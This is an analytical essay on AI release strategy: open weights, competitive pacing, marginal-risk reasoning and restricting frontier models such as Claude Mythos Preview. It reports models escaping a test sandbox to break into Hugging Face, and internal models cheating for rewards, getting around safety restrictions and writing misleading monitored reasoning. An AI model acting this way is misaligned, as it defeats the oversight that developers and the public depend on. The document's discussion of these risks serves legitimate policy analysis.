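Yet OpenAI itself has a gap between its internal systems and those it has released. By September 2026, one of its unreleased systems had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, sooner than Altman expected. Regular release narrows the gap only until the company builds something better. If a company releases every model but also uses each one to speed up its research, its staff may stay as far ahead of the public as before. The company could also narrow the gap by slowing its internal work.

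With hosted access, customers can use a model to write software or analyse data, but they gain little control over it. The company still sets the price, decides who may use the model and can withdraw it.

A model can harm outsiders even if the company has not released it. In an incident that became public in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Altman has called this the company's biggest wake-up call. But the incident is a stronger argument for secure testing than for public release, because giving customers access to the models would not have fixed the test environment.

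### The benefits and the cost of delay

Altman and Pachocki base their case for wide access to AI on the history of electricity. In the 1920s, rural Americans hauled water and washed clothes by hand, and power lines changed this within a generation. By the end of the century, average lifespan had risen by about 23 years. They credit much of the increase to better healthcare, sanitation and living standards, which electrification helped bring about. They expect AI to help people with medical bills, new businesses and scientific discoveries, and want everyone to have as much of it as they need.

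If AI brings forward a treatment by a year, some patients who would have died during that year will live. Much of the harm from delay would fall on people who are ill or poor now. Pachocki adds a more urgent reason, which is that defenders have a "narrow window" to secure critical computer systems with the best available models before attackers exploit the flaws. He calls the need for defensive systems the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, though he warns against using it as an excuse for recklessness.

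Withholding a new model, however, deprives people only of what it would add to the models they already have. Electricity is also a better precedent for wide access than for rapid release, since it spread over decades.

The risk of permanent harm matters more to the calculation. Suppose AI's benefits are the same every year, and a catastrophe would end them for good. A six-month delay loses half a year of benefits. If the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, it saves on average 1% of all future benefits, so it is worthwhile if those benefits would otherwise last more than 50 years. The answer changes if the delay reduces the risk by much less, or if people alive today are given extra weight. Those who favour quick release often doubt that waiting would make models much safer, and that question matters more to the dispute than the size of the benefits.

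A company could provide some of a model's benefits without releasing it. For example, it could use the model internally to design a drug and then sell the drug. OpenAI's 2025 statement mentions this option for dangerous models. But Altman regards access as valuable in itself because it gives people "agency over the future", and someone who receives a drug has no say in what the model works on next.

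### The commercial motive

OpenAI would have strong reasons to release models regularly even if none of these arguments were true, because it needs paying customers and new models attract them. According to ThePrint, it raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, and expects to spend $50 billion on computing power this year.

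In 2023, OpenAI cited a cap on investors' returns as protection against this pressure, saying the cap gave it less reason to risk "deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". It has since restructured and dropped the cap. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement.

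None of this makes the argument false, because laboratory tests miss some failures and society needs time to adapt regardless of who profits from a release. OpenAI also began releasing models in stages before it had a commercial product, and it earned nothing from GPT-2 in 2019.

The motive matters most where the argument relies on the company's own judgement, such as when it decides that a risk is bounded or that a model is ready. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes part of a New York Times report on one such decision. Two employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. A company that releases models in order to learn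 should have tried to learn from this warning.

OpenAI has also acted against its immediate commercial interest. After the break-ins, it froze some experiments and paused a major training run while it was preparing to sell shares. Altman owns no shares in OpenAI, but its president, Greg Brockman, has a stake worth at least $30 billion, according to 凤凰网. Altman and Pachocki write that the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape". Revenue doesn't discredit the case for release, but it is a good reason to let someone outside the company help decide when the exceptions apply.

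### The case for open weights

Publishing a model's weights spreads power more widely than selling access to it. Users can run the model on their own machines and adapt it to their own data, and the developer cannot raise the price or cut them off. Outside researchers can examine its internal workings and repeat one another's experiments on a version that never changes. OpenAI has published the weights of some smaller models but keeps its most powerful ones closed.

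Meta made the best-known case for open weights in July 2024, when it released Llama 3.1. In an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg argued that outside scrutiny would make models safer and that a few companies should not control the technology. He doubted that closed developers could keep their weights from foreign spies anyway. He also acknowledged that openness cost Meta little, because the company did not make its money by selling access to models.

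A year later, in July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote more cautiously that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. But Meta still supported publishing weights in general. In 2026 Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft urged American developers to do so to avoid losing customers to Chinese competitors, while Anthropic declined to endorse the approach, according to SiliconANGLE.

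Most of the leading open-weight models now come from China. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Moonshot, a Beijing company, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026 and called it its most capable open-weight model of roughly three trillion parameters. Moonshot built it by giving an earlier model, Kimi K3, much more reinforcement learning. Unusually, it also weakened the model on purpose before publishing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%.

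Kimi K3 had scored 33% on the same test, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. The public still received a model far better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot deserves credit for measuring the ability and reporting the result, which Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls unusually frank for a product launch. Maier also points out that nobody outside the company could check the figures until it published the weights. Moonshot did so on 4 November, and by then it was too late to withhold the model if outsiders found a bad result.

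Iterative deployment makes mistakes tolerable because the developer can withdraw the model, an option that open-weight release removes. Someone with suitable data could also try to restore Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills through further training, much as the Middlebury team trained GPT-2 to write propaganda.

A developer can reduce this problem by waiting to release the weights. OpenAI released GPT-2's weights in stages over nine months. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps, but for less than two weeks, which is very little time to discover how people will misuse a model.

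Supporters of open weights can reply that one more model adds little risk if similar ones are already available, and that permanence is part of the benefit. A hospital or a small country that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if a foreign company changes its terms. This is a good argument for models whose worst uses society can withstand. But if a model could help cause a catastrophe, the developer has to be right about the danger before it publishes the weights, because it cannot withdraw them afterward.

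## The case for continuing because competitors will

Some people in the industry argue that a careful company does more good at the frontier than behind it, because competitors will build the technology even if that company stops, and at the frontier it can influence how they do it. Anthropic has made this argument since at least 2023, and Amodei still makes it while also calling for the industry to slow down.

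The argument depends on four claims: rivals will go ahead whatever the careful company does, they are close enough behind to take its place, having a careful company in the lead makes rivals behave better, and safety researchers need the strongest models.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the need to do safety research on frontier systems as a major reason for the company's existence. Some dangers might appear only in models near human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how those methods change as models grow. Anthropic expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on them could produce convincing evidence of it.

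Anthropic acknowledged that capability research could hasten the arrival of dangerous technology. To limit this risk, it generally did not publish its capability research. It also chose to use the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, for safety research rather than release it. It began offering Claude to customers only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

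Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot is a small test of whether rivals go ahead regardless. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the public's first experience of a capable chatbot by some months at most. But Anthropic later reached the front of the field, which weakens the claim that a careful company cannot risk falling behind.

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei puts more weight on influencing the rest of the industry, a strategy he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its risk reports help the public oversee the industry. Responsible practices also attract good staff, which gives rivals a reason to copy them. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done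 this, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media.

Amodei says a leading company can do more to push others to improve, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

### How close the competitors are

The leading American companies are very close together. On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that scores models on a combined index of tests, put Anthropic's best model at 58, OpenAI's at 57 and Google's at 50. In the first week of November another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, led Anthropic's by 60 to 59, according to *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026). By 3 December Anthropic was ahead again on a related index from the same firm. A company that paused for two months could easily drop from first place to third. However,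 these rankings cover only public models, so they partly reflect when each company chose to release them.

Estimates for Chinese models vary more. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, runs its own tests, and so does its British counterpart, AISI, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of hacking ability from the research institute Epoch AI, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data on general ability from Epoch and METR. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) takes an open-weight model's score, finds the first day a public closed model reached it, and counts the days since.

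| Source | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Leading open-weight models | General | About 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |

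The gap seems to be narrowing. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. The last figure had grown to 93 by December because no better open model had come out. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the real lag is longer.

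The size of the gap also depends on the ability. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. A week later, UK and US government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found the same model far behind at hacking. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never turned one into full control over what the target ran, while the strongest models did so for 20 on average. General indexes can also mislead. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October to rely mostly on private tests, closed models' lead over open-weight models rose from 3 points to 12.

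A leading company's own releases may be part of the reason competitors are close behind. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training on the outputs of Anthropic's models. If the accusation is true, Anthropic's releases helped Moonshot catch up, and Anthropic cannot assume that Moonshot's progress would have happened anyway.

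The claim that rivals are close behind is much stronger within the United States than between countries. If every American company slowed by six weeks, the best American models would probably still be ahead of China's public models. An American company that slowed down alone would have almost no margin, but it would lose its place to another American company rather than to an authoritarian state.

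### Whether rivals follow a careful leader

The best recent evidence for the Race to the Top is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Amodei made the commitment in September 2026, and *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that Altman promised within hours that OpenAI would "do the same". Safety frameworks spread more slowly. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and the other companies in METR's count had published theirs by 2025.

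It is hard to tell how much of this happened because of Anthropic's lead. Altman made his promise after OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and governments had also pressed companies to publish frameworks. The recruiting story comes from Amodei's own experience. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suggests that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which could lead the companies they reject to overestimate how much recruits care about it.

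Matuschak's *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 essay, complained that the company had not explained why other laboratories would pay attention to its safety work or how it would resist its own incentives to accelerate. Amodei's account of recruiting answers the first question, but the question about incentives has become more pressing. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for slower progress.

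Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or large parts of its commercial lead, for its mission. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which he gave examples to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. His examples included supporting SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, imposing strict safeguards against biological misuse, delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to make them.

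Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have earned without these sacrifices, but it still grew very quickly. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei says that annual revenue rose from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. The examples are decent evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety, but weaker evidence that it would accept losing its competitive position.

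Calvin's own list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a revised safety framework that dropped the company's promise to slow down unilaterally. Amodei called the spending ordinary business and defended the revision as necessary flexibility. He added that much of what Calvin criticised follows from the Race to the Top, because that strategy is "hugely more effective" when the company running it is at the frontier.

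Mowshowitz's main objection is that this strategy starts two races at once. Anthropic's safety practices push rivals to be more careful, while its models push them to build superintelligence sooner. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the better practices don't make up for the faster race. He also argues that a company can run the Race to the Top from second place. Amodei concedes this in a footnote but says it works less powerfully from there. Anthropic had been blunter after the White House agreement of September 2026, when it said that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei later accepted that the company could have handled this better.

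Amodei denies that the strategy amounts to racing. He says the Race to the Top means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition for staff and customers to spread them, and that it has nothing to do with building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. This fairly describes the aim, but rivals respond to a stronger Claude the same way whatever Anthropic's reasons for building it.

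Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree most about how far careful development can reduce the danger. Amodei believes that developers who make the right choices can make the risks "very small", so spreading good practice is worth some acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks careful operation will not be enough for much more capable systems. If he is right, the time lost to acceleration outweighs the benefit of spreading good practice.

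### Whether safety research needs the strongest models

The 2023 claim about research has held up well as a description of the past. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the models of 2023 were not capable of significant deception, cheating or hacking, and that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

But he also calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of serious failure. If he is right, researchers already have models worth studying, and the need for research is a much weaker reason to train the next one than it was in 2023. A defender of Anthropic's position can answer that the next generation will probably fail in new ways, which researchers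 cannot study in advance. That is a reason to have access to strong models, but a company can study them without leading the field or selling them, and it can give outside researchers access too.

Anthropic has described the circumstances in which it would change course. In its 2023 essay, it said that if AI safety were essentially unsolvable, its role would be to sound the alarm. In a slightly less hopeless world, it might put its efforts into safety research and halting AI progress in the meantime. Amodei repeated in November 2026 that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. But the company also acknowledged in the essay that the worst cases might look like the best ones until someone builds a very powerful system, so a company that waits for clear evidence may get it too late.

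### The argument about China

Amodei considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Others cite the same concern to oppose even a slowdown. According to Grech, President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, arguing that it would give China a competitive advantage.

Amodei does not accept that conclusion. In Mowshowitz's summary, he argues that the United States has other means of restraining China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. The main one is controls on chip exports. The estimated lead of three to eight months leaves some room for precautions, although three months would not cover a year-long slowdown.

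In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. A slightly better model does not obviously bring military domination, since manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. An overwhelming American advantage might also provoke China to react. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh everything else, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

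The strength of this argument depends on the danger. A lead by democracies offers some protection against a government that could use the models it controls for cyberattacks or repression. If the main danger is that nobody controls the models, building them first brings no advantage. The concern about China also gives American companies no reason to race one another, except to the extent that their competition keeps the country ahead.

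### Why each company continues

Two companies can both prefer a joint slowdown and still continue at full speed. Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to slow down or continue. The invented scores below combine profit and safety, and higher scores are better.

| | B slows | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

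If B slows, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by slowing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by slowing. A therefore does better by continuing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both continue and get 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A promise alone doesn't change the result, because each company gains by breaking it, but a penalty can. Continuing is worth one extra point to a company whatever its competitors do, so a fine of 2 points is enough if a regulator always detects a breach. If detection is imperfect, the expected fine is 2 points multiplied by the chance of being caught, so slowing is the better choice when that chance is above 50%. A fine of 4 points would lower the threshold to 25%, so better verification allows smaller fines.

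Now suppose that the companies fear a disaster more, so that continuing alone is worth only 2 points instead of 4. A company would then slow if it expected its rival to slow, and continue if it expected its rival to continue. Let q be the probability, in A's opinion, that B will slow:

Expected result of slowing = 3q

Expected result of continuing = 2q + 1 × (1 − q) = q + 1

Slowing is better when q is more than one half. In this version, each company can choose to slow without the threat of a fine if it is confident enough that the other will slow too, and verification can provide that confidence.

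Amodei and Altman both say publicly that they want to pace the frontier, which fits the second version. Those who think commercial motives dominate will prefer the first. Inspection matters in both versions. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

More than two companies are competing. If Anthropic and OpenAI slowed together, Google could take the lead within weeks. Each additional company also makes an agreement harder to reach and to check. Amodei adds that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, which is why proposals for a coordinated slowdown usually give governments a role.

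### The marginal risk of one release

A narrower form of the competitor argument concerns the marginal risk of a single release, which is the risk it adds beyond what available models and tools already make possible. If criminals can already get equivalent help elsewhere, a company that withholds its model loses customers and prevents little harm. Some safety frameworks include clauses based on this reasoning that take effect after a rival's release.

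The reasoning is sound, but its conclusion depends on which existing model a new release is compared with. In the British and American tests of Kimi K3, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June 2026, reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 therefore adds six steps over GLM-5.2 but seems to add nothing over the American models.

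GLM-5.2 is a better comparison than the American models for judging misuse, because the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public versions keep them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The model completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the testers inferred from this that it could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is weaker evidence about well-protected targets.

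The argument that a release adds little marginal risk is harder to make for a company at the frontier, because nobody else offers what its best model can do. The Race to the Top calls for a company to stay in front, which makes this argument less convincing. But when several companies trade the lead every few weeks, each can compare its model with a rival's slightly older one and find only a small difference.

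Small differences add up because every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack is 0.2%, and companies allow any release that adds less than 0.5 percentage points. Over a year or two they publish eight models, each adding 0.4 points, so every release passes. The yearly chance is now 3.4%, seventeen times what it was. If it stays there for ten years, the chance of at least one such attack is about 29%, compared with 2% at the original level.

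No single company caused most of that increase, and each could truthfully have reported a small marginal risk. The second release would already have failed the test if it had been measured against the original baseline, because the total increase had reached 0.8 points. A regulator could therefore compare each new model with a baseline from a fixed date as well as with the latest competitor, or limit the total risk from all of them.

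The baseline risk can also fall when defenders repair software and learn to recognise attacks, or when a company withdraws a hosted model or strengthens its safeguards. Open-weight releases are harder to offset. The Decoder quotes AISI as describing the growing hacking ability of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

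## The case for keeping the strongest models restricted or internal

Withholding a model may prevent harm when it can do something that no available model can. Supporters argue that some abilities help attackers immediately but help defenders only after they have had time to prepare, and that a company cannot fully police what millions of customers do with a model.

A company can give a model only to chosen organisations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or keep it for its own staff.

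### Why timing and numbers favour attackers

An attacker needs only one software flaw and can use it the day a model finds it. The defender has to find the flaw, write and test a fix, and get every user to install it, which can take months. If both receive a new model on the same day, the attacker benefits first.

Defenders may still gain more in the end. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, written for Anthropic, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compare language models with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to see what makes it crash. Fuzzers helped attackers at first but are now a standard tool for defenders. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same path, because developers will use them to remove flaws before publishing their code. But they warn that the transition may be "tumultuous" and that attackers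 could have the advantage during it if companies release models carelessly.

Biological attacks are harder to defend against than hacking, since nobody can distribute a vaccine overnight like a software update. Even *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the blog AI Futures Notes that mostly opposes withholding models, says biology probably favours attackers more than hacking does. But it also says a company can refuse dangerous biological requests without hurting defenders much. In cybersecurity, by contrast, defenders and attackers often make the same requests.

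Safeguards on a public model also have to work against everyone who tries to defeat them. Suppose that 10,000 people each make 100 attempts to misuse a model, and the safeguards stop 99.9% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, each person has a 9.5% chance of getting through at least once, so about 950 people succeed. If the company bans each person after ten attempts, the number falls to about 100. Real attempts are not independent, because someone who finds a reliable method can share it. A company that gives a model only to 50 vetted organisations has a much easier task.

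### Claude Mythos Preview

Early in the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. According to the model's system card, Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's internal systems, so for the first time it carried out a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and said it would not make it generally available.

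In tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini and colleagues put the software on an isolated machine and asked the model to rank its files by how likely each was to contain a flaw. Separate copies of the model then searched the highest-ranked files, and a final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs in that search cost less than $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way into a system overnight and had a working attack the next morning.

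Mythos Preview improved most at turning known flaws into attacks. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced working attacks on flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. When the company repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working attacks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls this ability one of the main reasons for restricting the model. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to hack. The skill came with general improvements in programming and reasoning, so other companies' models were likely to acquire it too.

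Anthropic chose to withhold the model largely because of concerns about hacking. Its safety framework did not require the restriction. The company judged that catastrophic risks remained low, and that the risk from new kinds of biological weapons would have stayed low even with a general release.

Anthropic gave the model to defenders through a programme it describes in *Project Glasswing*. The eleven launch partners were the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom and Apple; the Linux Foundation; and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Its terms limited the partners to cybersecurity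 work.

On the day of the announcement, maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws Anthropic had found. Anthropic was paying security contractors to check reports by hand before sending them on, so that volunteers who maintain free software would not receive thousands of unconfirmed warnings at once.

### Whether the warning was marketing

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful it is. Anthropic had commercial reasons to seem far ahead, and it charged Glasswing participants more than twice what it later charged for Claude Fable 5. Outsiders could not check most of its findings, because publishing unrepaired flaws would help attackers. OpenAI had warned about GPT-2 in 2019 and later found no strong evidence of misuse.

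Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, distinguishes Anthropic's decision to restrict its model from OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. OpenAI was taking a general precaution because it did not know what effect cheap machine-written text would have. Anthropic had the specific concern that releasing its model would let anyone with a credit card obtain ways to break into nearly all the world's software. A specific claim is easier to test, and Anthropic made later checks possible by publishing hashes (short codes computed from documents) of many of its unpublished findings. When Anthropic publishes a document, anyone can recompute its hash and check that the text has not changed.

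Government testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) provided the first independent evidence. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level exercises in which a hacker must retrieve hidden text from a computer system. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025. AISI also tested Mythos Preview on a 32-step simulated attack, which it later used to test Kimi K3. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It was also the first model to finish the whole attack, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours, and it did so in three of ten attempts. As with Kimi K3, these results are weaker evidence about well-defended systems, partly because the model was not penalized for setting off an alarm.

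Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined about 15 hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits a flaw, and compared the result with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

According to the review, some sceptics had found the two models equally good because they tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one the Glasswing partners received. Others had used tests so easy for both models that neither could score much higher.

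Epoch AI was less certain that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Glasswing had paid for a lot of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used library for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

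Epoch AI concluded that the model's hacking abilities were not just "hype" and that developers would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks if those abilities became widely available. Some informed observers remained unsure. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin responds to criticism that his video about the model was too alarmist, and puts the chance that people had overstated its abilities at 50/50. The evidence most clearly supports Anthropic's claims about the model's ability to exploit flaws, which was also the company's main reason for restricting it. The thousands of newly found flaws that Anthropic reported are less convincing evidence of a sudden jump in ability.

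These results cannot establish Anthropic's motives. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the company in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI sincerely fear it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he insisted "this is not a marketing stunt" and said many senior people sound calmer in the press than in private. He gave up his job to say this, which makes him more credible about his colleagues' sincerity. But people can sincerely overestimate a danger, and a company can profit from a true warning, so the independent tests are better evidence than anyone's account of motives.

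### Opening access with safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. Anthropic said it had spent those months building better safeguards.

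Anthropic built these safeguards around classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse. The classifiers redirect flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. These include hacking requests, most questions about biology and chemistry, and suspected attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests. It invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on nearly any request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although AISI made progress towards one during a brief test.

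Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible. It aimed to make jailbreaks require enough time and resources that it could catch attackers before they used them on a large scale. In the example of the 10,000 attackers, this means banning people sooner rather than blocking every attempt.

In mid-June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the version for defenders, and Anthropic suspended access to both. Access began to return on 1 July, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Kanchwala writes in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* that by then Anthropic had worked with regulators on the safeguards and added a classifier to block attempts to exploit flaws. Within a month, Anthropic had changed safeguards that it had considered strong enough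 for a general release.

The restriction gave defenders a useful but short head start. Anthropic's disclosure rules allow up to 135 days before it publishes the details of a flaw, so the limit for a flaw reported on 7 April was 20 August. Some flaws were probably still unrepaired when Fable 5 came out, and for those the classifiers had to replace the protection the restriction had provided.

Other companies' models also limit how long a restriction can help. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) reported in late June that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had issued a joint warning about AI. Uren inferred that the agencies no longer thought it possible to confine powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. That view was somewhat premature for the most advanced skills, since Kimi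 K3, tested a month later, never gained full control through any of the 41 browser flaws. But if open-weight models are four to seven months behind at hacking, as AISI estimated, withholding a model gains only months. That is long enough to fix a web browser, but probably not the old equipment in hospitals and factories, which owners seldom update.

### Keeping models inside the company

OpenAI took a similar approach over the summer. It slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August. On 1 September the company said Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It still planned to release the model broadly, but would initially limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as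 Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

A company may also keep a model internal for ordinary reasons. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which staff used heavily for programming and generating data. It was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that a company considers an unreleased model dangerous.

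Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that employees at the two companies were discussing whether to release the next generation of models at all. Many no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The article's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

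The sources gave two technical reasons for restricting the strongest models. As models become more capable, they get better at cheating to earn training rewards, including by getting around safety restrictions. The most advanced internal models also sometimes leave out the written reasoning that companies monitor, or write a misleading version of it.

Staff debated whether to restrict frontier models to internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the control problem could be solved, while others wanted training to stop. Mills describes a possible compromise in which companies keep the strongest models internal and outsiders benefit from them through products for business, science or mathematics. Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

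An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed a pretraining run to improve security.

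Two dozen sources are a lot for a report of this kind, but they are anonymous, and the article does not report what share of staff agree with them. Neither company denied the gap between internal and public models in its published reply. Pachocki's public warning about monitoring models' reasoning supports one of the technical claims. Outsiders have much less evidence that the models are close to uncontrollable.

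Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in June 2024, originally planned to release nothing until it had built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, told Bloomberg that the company's first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. The founders argued that having no products to launch could protect the company's safety work from short-term commercial pressure.

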